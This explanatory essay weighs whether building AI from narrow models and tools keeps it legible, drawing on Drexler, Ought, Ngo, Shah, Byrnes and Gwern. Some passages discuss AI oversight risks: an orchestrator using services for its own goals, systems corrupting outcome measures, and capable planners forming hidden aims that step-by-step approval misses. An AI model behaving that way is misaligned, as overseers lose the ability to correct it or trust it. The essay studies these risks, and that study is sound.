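# Building AI systems from narrow models and tools as a way to keep them legible

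## What composite systems are and what it means to read one

A composite AI system consists of several models and ordinary programs that pass one another results such as search queries, records, plans and pieces of code. Other AI systems consist of one model that takes in a task and gives out an answer. Engineering papers usually call composite systems "compound AI systems". The researcher Eric Drexler, who favours building AI as composite systems, describes them as collections of services.

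A person can read the messages that the parts of a composite system pass to each other, whereas the inside of a model is a very large collection of numbers. Some researchers see this as a reason to build capable AI from modest parts. Critics answer that integrated models will outperform composite systems, or that people learn less from the messages than they think.

### Models, weights and training

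A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Programmers choose a training procedure rather than setting the weights themselves, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes on an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of an image network whose early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces. Because such features arise in training, no design document lists them. Interpretability researchers try to recover them afterwards, and by late 2026 their methods were turning up far more material than anyone could read, according to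 *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

Developers usually train a network end to end. They score the final output and adjust the weights that produced it, with no target for the steps in between. This works because the network is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, then adjust all the weights at once to reduce it. The procedure doesn't require any intermediate step to match something a person would recognise, such as "revenue in 2025".

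A general model, such as GPT-6 or Claude, is trained for many kinds of task, while a narrow model is trained or tuned for one. Authors draw the line in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such predictors to related problems, like finding where small molecules bind. For dividing work among components, it makes more sense to call AlphaFold 3 narrow, because it can't do unrelated tasks such as reading an annual report.

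### Components and what passes between them

The usual definition of a composite system comes from a blog post out of the University of California, Berkeley. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined one as a system that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components", which may be repeated calls to a model, retrievers (programs that search a collection of documents) or other external tools. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, a survey of the field, wrote the idea as a formula:

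system = f(L, C, D)

Here L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design that connects them. The formula is only notation, but it makes clear that changing D makes a different system, even with the same models and tools.

The Berkeley definition is broad enough to include the method Google used to score its Gemini model on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. A short program sampled 32 answers to each question from the same model and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. The log would contain 32 complete attempts at each question and no separate stages, so a system can be composite without being much easier to follow.

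Suppose someone asks how much a company's revenue grew between its 2024 and 2025 annual reports, and a composite system answers using four components in sequence. Before any question arrives, software cuts the reports into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The first component, a retriever, converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to it, here one from each report. An extractor, a small model tuned to pull figures out of text, returns the record (2024: 412, 2025: 473), in millions of dollars. A calculator, which is an ordinary program, computes (473 − 412) / 412 and returns 14.8%. A writer model puts that into a sentence.

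Each handover is an interface, the point where one component's output becomes another's input. An output that crosses an interface is an intermediate artifact if someone can store and read it. The pipeline produces three intermediate artifacts before the answer: the passages, the record and the percentage.

Now let the extractor return 437 for 2025, with two digits swapped.

| Component | Output in the sound run | Output in the faulty run |
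|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Two passages, with revenue of 412 and 473 | The same two passages |
| Extractor | 2024: 412, 2025: 473 | 2024: 412, 2025: 437 |
| Calculator | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| Writer | "Revenue grew by 14.8%." | "Revenue grew by 6.1%." |

A reader who doubts the answer can work backwards. The difference between 437 and 412 is 25, and 25 divided by 412 is about 6.1%, so the calculator worked correctly. The record has 437, but the passage from the 2025 report has 473. Comparing these two numbers is enough to trace the error to the extractor. The developer can then replace the extractor and leave the rest alone, or add a check on its output. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes such programmatic checks on the intermediate steps of a chain. A few lines of code that reject any record whose figures do not appear in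 the source passages would probably have caught 437.

Even in this small example, the trail has limits. Suppose the retriever had returned a passage on the revenue of one division instead of the whole company. The extractor would copy the figure accurately and the calculator would divide correctly, so every artifact would agree with the one before it, and only someone who went back to the annual reports would notice the error. The record is also good evidence of what determined the percentage only because the calculator receives no inputs beyond those recorded. If the writer model gets the passages as well, it can produce its own figure, and the reader has to check that the sentence repeats the calculator's number.

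Given the same question and both reports, a monolithic model, one with no separate components, might return only "6.1%". A reader could check the reports and discover that the answer is wrong, but couldn't tell why from the output. The model may have swapped two digits, divided incorrectly, used the figure for one division or reproduced an old number from its training data, and the output would look the same in each case. To find the cause, a developer has to experiment by changing the input and watching the answer, or examine the model's weights and internal activity.

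Many current models write out a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. That text might well contain "437 − 412", and it would help. But the text doesn't go to a calculator that can use only the written figures, so it remains unclear whether the written step is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the output. A composite system's record doesn't leave that question open in the same way.

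### From fixed pipelines to single models

Designs differ most in what determines the next step. In the revenue pipeline, a programmer decided the steps in advance and wrote them into the code. Anthropic calls this a workflow, and anyone who reads the code knows which steps will run.

Many of the systems companies used in 2025 were of this kind. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with systems in production or pilot use, and 16 of the teams had predefined workflows. One system for medical insurance approvals always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, though a model can act freely within each step. Teams said they wanted control and human oversight for reliability. In the accompanying survey, 59% of systems coordinated more than one model, though that figure is based on only 22 answers. The reasons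 were not always architectural. Some teams kept an old model running because their prompts depended on its particular behaviour. The data end in November 2025, so the shares may have changed since.

A single agent is one general model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. The model's output determines which tool to use and when, and everything it has done so far stays in one running context. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request such as a search query or the expression (473 − 412) / 412. An ordinary program runs the request and returns the result. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems because nobody has to foresee the steps, but warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

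An orchestrator adds a layer above this. It is a component, often a general model, that splits the task, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. One company's revenue wouldn't require this, but for forty companies, an orchestrator could give ten to each of four subagents, which are model instances with their own contexts, and collect the growth figures. That makes a multi-agent system. Anthropic built Claude's Research feature along these lines. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company described subagents that explore different aspects of a question in parallel and condense their findings for a lead agent.

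Condensing work into messages leaves out information a reader may need. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent keeps all its history in one memory stream, while a multi-agent system has to compress the shared picture into messages and loses some of it. For example, the orchestrator may receive "14.8%" without the passages behind it. Anyone who reads only the messages won't see those passages either, and has to open the subagent's own log to find a misread digit.

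The monolithic model is the opposite extreme from the fixed pipeline. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) note in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* that a system with only one model has no point at which it can observe an intermediate result and act on it. They list eight design patterns for composite systems, and the revenue pipeline uses two of them, a retriever and a tool executor. A third, the verifier, checks an output against set criteria and triggers another attempt if it doesn't meet them. The gate that would have caught 437 is a simple verifier, and it needs an interface where it can check the intermediate result.

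Researchers disagree on whether a single agent with tools is a composite system. Kim and colleagues count it as a single system, because all perception, planning and action happen in one loop under one model, "even when employing tool use". Zaharia and colleagues include ChatGPT Plus, in which the model determines when to browse the web or run code, among their examples of compound systems.

The boundary between a tool and a subagent is not firm either. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent delegates to a subagent through a tool call, just as it would call a calculator. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converts a multi-agent design into a single agent that selects from a library of skills. The single agent performs nearly as well as the original while using less text and time, until the library holds too many skills that are hard to tell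 apart.

The label matters less to a reader than where the interfaces fall. Suppose a single agent answers the revenue question. The log holds its search query and the retrieved passages, but no extracted record, because the agent processes the passages itself. If it calls the calculator, the two figures appear in the call, and a reader who finds 437 there can trace the error as before. If it does the subtraction internally, the log ends at the passages, and the remaining steps are as hidden as they would be in a monolithic model. The same agent may use the calculator on one run and not on the next. How much of its work people can read depends on how much of it passes through tools, which no programmer has fixed in advance.

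### What a reader may want

Legibility is the degree to which people can understand, in their own terms, how a system reached its result. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. Its companion report on AI agents treats legibility more fully, as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to the people who deploy, operate and use the agent and to outsiders it affects. The report distinguishes this from auditability, which concerns whether authorised people can reconstruct and verify what the agent did. A complete log makes a system auditable, but the system may still not be legible if the log runs to fifty thousand lines.

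"Accessible" has to mean accessible to a particular reader. Anyone who has seen a set of accounts can understand the record (2024: 412, 2025: 473). If the extractor had been a program that queried a financial database, a programmer would have understood its query, but a shareholder probably wouldn't have.

People may also want to read a system for different reasons. Someone investigating a failure wants to know what the system did, including which passages it retrieved and which figures it sent to the calculator. The pipeline supplies all of this. A developer who wants to prevent the next error needs to know why this one happened, and the pipeline supplies only part of the reason. It shows that the wrong percentage came from the record and that the record came from the extractor, but not why the extractor, itself a neural network, swapped two digits. Dividing the system is useful because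 it confines the unreadable part to a smaller component with a visible input and output, but it doesn't explain what happens inside that component.

An investor about to act on the figure may care about neither and want only to check that it is right. They can find both numbers in the annual reports and divide them in a minute. This check works just as well on a monolithic model's answer, and it would expose the wrong-division error that the pipeline's own artifacts hide. Evidence that a system has one of these properties is therefore weak evidence that it has the others. Finding that people locate errors faster with a log does not establish that they understand the system, and people may be able to verify every answer from a system whose workings nobody can explain.

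The revenue question is an easy case because its steps have names in ordinary accounting and its artifacts fit on a few lines. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is few enough for a person to read. But some of the pipelines in their interviews had more than 20 subtasks, and open-ended agents can run for much longer. Are interfaces still easier to read than weights when the trail is that long and its contents are more complicated than two numbers? And can systems with readable interfaces perform as well as models that don't have to put their intermediate results into a form people can follow?

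## The case for building from bounded parts

Advocates of composite systems tend to claim both that dividing a system keeps its operation visible and that developers have practical reasons to divide it even if they don't care about legibility. Drexler (2019) set out both claims at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, in which advanced AI arrives as a single agent with general abilities that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler expected general ability to come instead from a growing stock of services, each doing a particular task within limits on time and resources. When no service could do a task, other services would build one that could.

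### What a single box hides

Drexler thought that even if no one made neural networks readable, people could understand and control a system well enough at the level above, where components receive inputs and pass on results, as they do in the revenue pipeline.

Some controls at this level work even when a component's internals are hard to understand. A component can't pass on information it never had, even in a hidden code, so an extractor that has seen only two annual reports can't disclose the directors' private emails. Drexler also argued that a component trained with a good external tool won't develop the same skill internally, because the skill would take up capacity and training time. If so, a system trained with a calculator should call it, and each call leaves a record. But this holds only if training pushes the component to economise. Otherwise, a model can learn arithmetic anyway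 and do some sums without calling the calculator, which leaves no record.

An observer can also learn what a system is working on from the calls between its components. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service that synthesises nerve poisons for delivery in food should set off an alarm, and an observer doesn't need to understand how the services work to notice it.

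Drexler called the apparent simplicity of a single integrated agent an illusion. An agent that can do organic chemistry, manage a company's finances and design machinery must contain something equivalent to each of those skills, along with some way of coordinating them. Combining them in one agent doesn't remove any of that mechanism and only hides how the work is organised.

The argument is sound but incomplete. An integrated agent needs functions equivalent to those of a composite system, but they may not divide into the pieces a person would have chosen. A network might handle chemistry and machine design with overlapping mechanisms that have no name in either subject. If it works better that way, it contains mechanisms that a set of readable components could not have reproduced.

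### Why developers might divide systems anyway

On practical grounds, Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated network end to end on all the tasks that general ability covers, because those tasks have many different goals. He asked what the inputs and outputs would be for one system that holds conversations, drives a car and does AI research, and what single measure of success would train it well on all three.

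He also thought that focused skills transfer better to new situations. Data gathered from driving will rarely include a child chasing a ball into the road, though children often chase balls on playgrounds. A separate model of how people behave, trained on a much wider range of situations, could fill that gap. Developers can test such a component by itself and reuse the version that works in later products. They can also commission competing versions, or have one component check another's proposals for faults.

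The argument about training objectives has aged badly. Developers of large language models found that a network trained to predict the next piece of a text can learn from writing about driving, playgrounds and organic chemistry. They then train the same network further on many tasks. Drexler was right that general ability involves many objectives, but these turned out not to require separate networks. The general model also provides much of the reuse he expected from a library of components, since one expensive training run serves thousands of applications. None of this affects the case for separate testing and rival checks.

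Drexler defended the rest in emails to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed his report and later published excerpts of the emails with his permission. Shah holds that, given enough computing power, data and model size, an integrated system will outperform a modular one on any particular task. Drexler answered that any mechanism that integrates skills inside a single agent should be just as available for joining services. Services can pass each other lists of numbers instead of text. Developers can jointly tune components that often work together, and software can match a new task to the service whose past tasks are most like it.

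Drexler added that dividing work between distant skills loses little, because such skills have few direct links. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, for example, make little use of one another. He attributed this sparseness to the tasks themselves, not to the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that it does come from human limits, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue the point further. As a test, a commenter proposed connecting the internal layers of a network that plays a Mario game to those of one that translates Greek, training them together, and seeing whether the connections grow strong. The success of general models doesn't settle the matter, because one network can hold many skills without using any links between them.

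Drexler's answer on integration makes services perform more like one system by having them exchange lists of numbers and tuning them jointly, but this leaves less for a person to read. Shah pointed out that the more tightly the services are integrated, the harder it is to say what information any one of them lacks, and the controls at the boundaries depend on knowing that. Drexler's report argues plausibly that composite systems can be readable and that they can be well integrated, but it is less convincing on whether one system can be fully both.

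### Plans that people can inspect

By 2023 language models could do many kinds of task, so Drexler revised the proposal. In his "open agency" model, the parts of the system are roles. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people use those comparisons to choose a plan, and other agents carry it out in small steps with schedules and budgets. A large general model could fill any or all of the AI roles. The boundaries now limit what a model has to do on a given occasion, whereas in 2019 they mostly limited what a component could do.

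Building a factory is one of his examples of work that suits this arrangement. The company gives its goal and budget to several models, or to one model many times, and gets back a dozen plans. Critics check the plans for missing permits or costs that don't add up, and managers pick one. Contractors and task-specific agents then do the first stage, and monitors compare the result with the plan before the second begins.

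In this design the plan has to exist as an intermediate artifact, because other components must act on it. Those components must be able to use the plan, but Drexler allowed that people might not always be able to follow it. He proposed screening out such plans, since "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". He was willing to let the models that draft and test proposals exchange messages nobody can read, as long as the proposals themselves are clear. People inspecting an open agency therefore get a full account of the actions the system proposes, but not necessarily of how it arrived at them.

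Later that year Drexler extended the scheme under the name "role architectures". He recommended running each model on separate episodes with designated inputs, so that it carries no private memory from one task to the next. Where a system needs lasting memory, he wanted its contents in a form that people could audit, though he admitted that this might reduce capability. He argued that roles are still worth using when a single model can do everything, because a sufficiently general model makes them easy to add. Two similar roles may need only two different prompts, and a further round of checking takes computing time where a human organisation would have to pay a salary. Drexler thought the long record of simple, general networks beating elaborate hand-designed ones concerned how developers build models, and didn't imply that the workflows for using them should be simple.

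Using one general model everywhere weakens one of the benefits Drexler claimed in 2019, when he wrote that independent checks depend on diversity among the systems doing the checking. A critic and a proposer that run on the same weights have learned from the same data and are likely to share some blind spots. Giving them different prompts and information helps make them more independent, though probably not as much as separate training would.

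### What combines the parts

A system built from bounded parts needs something to put them together. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which grew out of several conversations with Drexler, focuses on that problem. Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably replace people at most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought that after that point, powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

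Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, and the impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the essay. He allowed that a capable system might have modules, but he thought that a developer who insists on modules and interfaces that people can understand will lose to one who lets training find them, because people don't know what the best internal structures are.

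Ngo argued that for new tasks, where nobody has laid out the steps, the component that combines the services would need a broad understanding of the world. It would have to plan, assign work to the other services and follow a project over a long period. If training also gave it goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Limits on those services would then do little good, because the component directing them would have no such limits.

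Shah defended Drexler's argument, noting that a system with broad understanding can still have a bounded task. A translation system, for example, may know a great deal about the world but only translate. He added that people can monitor which services the combiner calls and restrict the information each one receives, and that the combiner could itself consist of several bounded services. Ngo had anticipated this last reply and said that the real disagreement would then be about how competitive the divided version was. Shah agreed that the answer depended on how well such work can be split up.

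Neither of them could settle this in 2019, and it remains partly open, but practice since then offers some evidence. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used predefined workflows, where the combiner is ordinary code and Ngo's worry doesn't arise. Such systems handle only tasks whose steps someone foresaw. Where developers wanted open-ended work, as in Claude's Research feature, they used a general model as the orchestrator, much as Ngo expected. A person can read the requests that this orchestrator sends out and spot one that doesn't belong in the task, but the reasons behind the requests stay inside a model as large and opaque as any other.

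### Supervising steps instead of results

Dividing a system does not by itself make the parts meaningful. Ought, a non-profit research lab, explained why in 2022 with the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without being given the rules. MuZero has three networks. One turns the observed board into an internal state, one predicts how a move changes that state, and one estimates which moves are good. The developers trained all three together on reward, so the networks only have to choose good moves in combination. The internal state needn't correspond to anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a readable model of the game.

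Ought's conclusion was that the method of training matters as much as the division into parts. It distinguished supervising outcomes from supervising process. Write θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the adjustable weights of each component. Under outcome supervision, developers choose all of them together to minimise a single error:

minimise L(final output) over θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ

Under process supervision, each component has its own target:

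for each component i, minimise Lᵢ(output of component i) over θᵢ

Suppose, for example, that the developer of the revenue pipeline trains the extractor only on whether the final percentage is right. A record of (2024: 100, 2025: 114.8) gives 14.8%, just as the correct record does. Outcome supervision scores both records equally, so nothing stops the extractor from drifting towards the false one, whose numbers appear in no annual report. A separate target for the extractor, such as agreement with figures that people copied from the reports, rules out the false record.

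To supervise process on a large task, somebody first has to reduce it to short steps that make sense independently. Ought worked through the question of whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

1. Clarify the question: which kind of supplement, what benefits, and what would decide the matter.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. For each study, ask whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised trial or a combined analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
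4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarise the studies that remain, or, if none do, relax the question and search again.

Ought's main argument about capability was that people can demonstrate and judge the steps of a model's work more easily than its final answer. Someone who asks whether a supplement works, for example, may never find out whether it helped. Training a system on the results of a thirty-year forecast or a new AI policy means waiting for those results, but a supervisor can judge today whether each reasoning step is good. Ought feared that AI trained on outcomes would improve faster at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, than at tasks that call for wisdom.

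The other argument concerned gaming. Developers who score a system on its results have to measure whether those results seem good, and it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt that measure than to do the work. If people judge each step before anything depends on it, there is no measure of a distant result to corrupt.

Most practical systems fall somewhere between the two methods, as Ought's own examples make clear.

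| Task | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Train one network to turn questions into answers | Train separate networks to write search queries, extract passages and summarise them, each on human examples or feedback | Keep the separate steps, but learn whatever search strategy leads to highly rated answers |
| Advising a business | Train on which past decisions brought good returns | Imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools | Imitate such decisions, then let an opaque predictor of long-term results choose among the ones that look equally good |

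Ought acknowledged that a developer can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end. Any weights that training on the separate targets can produce are also available when training on the single target, so the best end-to-end solution does at least as well on the measure L as the one with readable parts. This guarantee doesn't cover performance on new kinds of input or anything L leaves out, and it is of no use where nobody can compute L. But when a product has a score attached, it puts developers under constant pressure to give up the separate targets.

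Ought hoped an evaluator could push the other way by rejecting any proposed change that would blur a component's role, even if the change raised the score. One commenter on Ought's post asked why anyone maintaining a commercial system would install such an evaluator, and the post doesn't give a good answer. The commenter thought modular systems might win on price instead. A company building a robot arm could train one network end to end to turn camera images into movements, or it could join a general vision network to a general control network and share the cost of both with other companies that use them. This is Drexler's reuse argument again, and it has the same weakness, because a general model's training costs are also spread across many uses.

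### A test on school mathematics

For a while, there was evidence that supervising the process could also give better performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models, which are models that score solutions, on MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. One was trained on whether final answers were right, and the other on about 800,000 marks that people gave to individual steps. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how often the solution each reward model scored highest had the right answer.

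The reward model trained on steps did better throughout, and its lead grew as the number of candidate solutions rose. The solutions it picked solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems. OpenAI described this as a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance developers give up to make a system safer, and here the safer method also scored higher. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether the result would extend beyond mathematics.

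Developers of later reasoning models mostly had a model write a long chain of thought and rewarded it if a program confirmed the final answer, instead of rewarding individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way, and in January 2025 it reported about 97% on the same subset of MATH. R1 was a newer and stronger model, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. But developers could go far past the 2023 result without paying people to mark steps, which removed most of the economic case for process supervision in mathematics.

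There was also a technical reason for building from bounded parts. A reward model that judges steps is itself a neural network, and the model in training can learn to game it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned judges of steps bring back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that developers had escaped by using programs to check final answers. It proposes having programs check the steps too. Each component declares what type of output it returns, and a program tests every output against the declaration.

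This comes close to what advocates of composite systems want, since it depends on clear interfaces and needs no human marking. But type checks are weak. In the revenue pipeline, a type check would reject a record that lacked a year or had a word in place of a figure, but it would accept the misread 437 because 437 is a number. Catching that error takes a check on content, which somebody has to think of for each component.

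The 2023 experiment tested a single model's written reasoning. The steps in that reasoning were not separate components, and no other program was restricted to using them. The result is evidence about whether step-by-step feedback is a good way to train, and only indirectly about whether composite systems perform well.

### What a supervisor can recognise

In process supervision, an AI prints out a proposed step, a person approves it, and the step happens. The method is attractive because everyone seems to know what the system is doing, but the AI may do a lot of unseen computation between printouts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems that learn by reinforcement, was unconvinced when he first read about the method, though he later granted it some merit. He objected that calling the printouts the process treats a hope as a plan, because developers hope the text reflects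 what matters in the unseen computation but nothing in the method ensures it.

He came to think that the phrase covered two proposals. Ought's version limits how much hidden computation goes into any step. The other version, which Byrnes worked out in an exchange with the writer Holden Karnofsky, allows hours of it, but trains the AI only on a person's judgement of each proposed step beforehand, never on the step's real-world consequences. An AI trained this way gets no reward for money or influence it picks up along the way, and Byrnes agreed that this removes one route by which training could teach a system to seek power. He still thought that a system capable of hours of inventive planning might form aims of its own, which the people approving its individual steps would not necessarily notice.

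His other worry was performance. An AI designing an aircraft might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. Even if the question is excellent, training can encourage it only if the supervisor recognises it as better than thousands of similar questions that lead nowhere, which takes most of the knowledge the AI has built up over the project. Byrnes also cited a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like that. A system that learns only from what its supervisors approve in advance will not learn such moves unless the supervisors investigate for long enough to see the point.

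Byrnes wrote that if each small step contains little hidden computation, he stops fearing secret plans but also stops believing that the system can do much of value. Ngo described nearly the same dilemma for services. Byrnes was writing about future systems far more capable than those of 2023. For the systems of that time, he thought small steps might not reduce performance and might even improve it. His objection is weak for tasks like the literature review, where an expert can judge each step on its merits. It matters most for discoveries, where the value of a step may not be apparent until later.

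### Keeping the neural parts small

Conjecture, an AI safety company, was among the groups that tried to build on these ideas. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) announced a plan to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose limits people could know beforehand. The company contrasted this with the prevailing practice of training powerful end-to-end models that work for reasons nobody understands. A later Conjecture page describes, in terms close to Drexler's, training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly, and combining them with other components to automate real work. The method moves on to harder work as the simpler kind becomes reliable.

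One of the proposal's authors argued in an online discussion that no theory predicts which problems need a neural network and which can be solved with ordinary code. Engineers should therefore write as much as they can in code, keep the neural parts small, and learn from experience where the limits are. If they can't be confident that a design will behave as intended, they can choose a different one instead of building it.

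In 2023 some alignment researchers defended agents built from language-model calls on similar grounds. They compared a larger model working alone with a smaller one that reaches the same performance inside a more elaborate program. The smaller model has less room for hidden reasoning, and more of the work passes between components as text. The comparison assumes that the program can make up for the model's smaller size, which the argument alone can't establish.

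The results of these plans offer only limited evidence. Ought put its principles into Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts details from them, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. That work already has accepted steps, which a reader can check against the source. The success of such a product is therefore little evidence about forecasting or policy, the tasks for which Ought thought process supervision mattered most. Conjecture withheld most of its technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful general systems, so outsiders had little to test. Its later page mainly promotes automating business workflows.

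In the same online discussion, a critic told the Conjecture author that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, and would probably do so again with this method. The author answered that this was a problem for governments to solve, since choosing opaque capabilities is a political choice. That may be right, but it drops half of Drexler's argument, which was that developers would build from readable parts because it was in their interest.

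## The case that integrated models win

Shah stated the opposing view most clearly in his 2019 exchange with Drexler. He claimed that an opaque, integrated system will beat a transparent, modular one on any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size. He expected modular systems to come first and integrated ones to gradually replace them as all three grew.

The claim is only about performance on the task. Shah conceded that a structured system would generalise better to cases unlike its training data, which would make it more robust and flexible.

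Shah gave four arguments. The strongest is that researchers in computer vision, language processing and robotics had made large gains by replacing modular designs with networks trained end to end. The others are analogies with people. Academics who work across fields sometimes make contributions that more experienced specialists miss, which suggests that ways of solving problems carry over between subjects. Psychologists have worked for decades on explicit theories of people, yet everyone's unspoken understanding of other people is far better than those theories. Finally, Shah guessed that people split large tasks into parts only because their brains and experience are limited.

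That last point is a guess used to dismiss the most obvious counterexample. If large tasks divide naturally into smaller ones, as Drexler thought, then people split them for a good reason that would also apply to machines.

The word "enough" also makes the claim hard to test. If a composite system beats an integrated one today, Shah can answer that the integrated one needs more computing power. A single comparison can't refute him, but a series of them could show whether the gap closes as models grow.

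Shah treated this question as separate from whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals of their own. He thought they might well stay specialised for bounded tasks, but still worried that training could produce a system that plans towards some other goal. He also agreed with a commenter that some designs fall in between, such as services trained jointly through a shared component, and expected these to become harder to interpret as training went on.

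### Chess, speech and the bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He described a pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them, but then progress levels off. Eventually a breakthrough comes from a method that uses much more computation, through search or learning.

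Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more computing. Vision researchers gave up their hand-designed searches for edges and simple solid shapes. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

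A fixed pipeline builds in its designer's idea of how to solve the problem. The revenue pipeline, for example, follows an accountant's method, which is to find the figures, copy them out and divide. Any interface a person designs reflects a guess about which intermediate results matter.

But Sutton's cases are about using more computation and don't show that dividing a system is a mistake. Learning played only a small part in the 1997 chess program. A composite system can also use extra computation, for example by drafting fifty plans instead of five. Drexler held that the lesson applies to building models, not to the workflows around them. The pattern counts most heavily against steps that a programmer fixed in advance, and much less against a learned orchestrator that divides each task afresh.

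Sutton's cases are also easier to score than many tasks. A game has a winner, and a transcript either matches the recording or doesn't, so researchers could easily score every attempt and train systems on the results. His examples give little guidance on business strategy or public policy, where success is harder to measure.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a related argument about people, in response to Karnofsky's proposal to build powerful AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the choice itself.

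Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person checking a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of decisions. People can also add errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human judgement at first helped a good deal. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

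The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent that takes no action except to answer is a tool, so the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. Gwern added that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless. Like the guarantee for end-to-end training, this argument applies only to the best possible system, which training may not find. A critic of the essay replied that tools and agents would specialise instead, with very large models trained on static data supplying most of the intelligence.

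Gwern's economic argument applies much more strongly to a composite system that needs a person to approve each artifact before the next component runs than to one that keeps a log for someone to read afterwards. Waiting for approval slows everything down, while keeping a log adds almost no delay. Agency can even create more interfaces, because many of the useful actions on Gwern's list, such as querying a database or running outside software, are what developers now call tool calls. The economic pressure Gwern described favors removing people from the loop, but it doesn't necessarily favor moving the work back inside the model.

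### One expensive model, many cheap adaptations

Drexler's 2019 report appeared shortly before GPT-2, an early general language model from OpenAI. In 2023 a reader who still agreed with much of it argued that it had missed foundation models, which are general models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. The reader illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that training a separate model to automate a task costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion. For N tasks, in billions of dollars:

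separate models: 1,000 × N

one general model: 999 + N

For a single task the costs are equal. For a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the general model about $1.1 trillion.

The same reader expected some specialisation to survive, because a general model costs more to run. A company might adapt a general model for translation and then compress it until it did little else, whereas a model that ran a whole company would need all its breadth. So the objection damages Drexler's picture of how services come into being, but it still allows for systems made of many components. Most of the components would descend from a few base models, and a fault in a base model could turn up in every component derived from it.

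### What a message leaves out

Training costs explain why developers build general models. An integrated system should also do a given task better than a divided one, partly because the parts of a divided system communicate through messages, which usually contain less information than the sender had.

Call the thing a reader wants to know X, the material the sender has read Y, and the message Z. If the sender writes the message from Y alone, then

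I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. This is the data processing inequality. No receiver, however capable, can recover information the message dropped unless it has another source for it.

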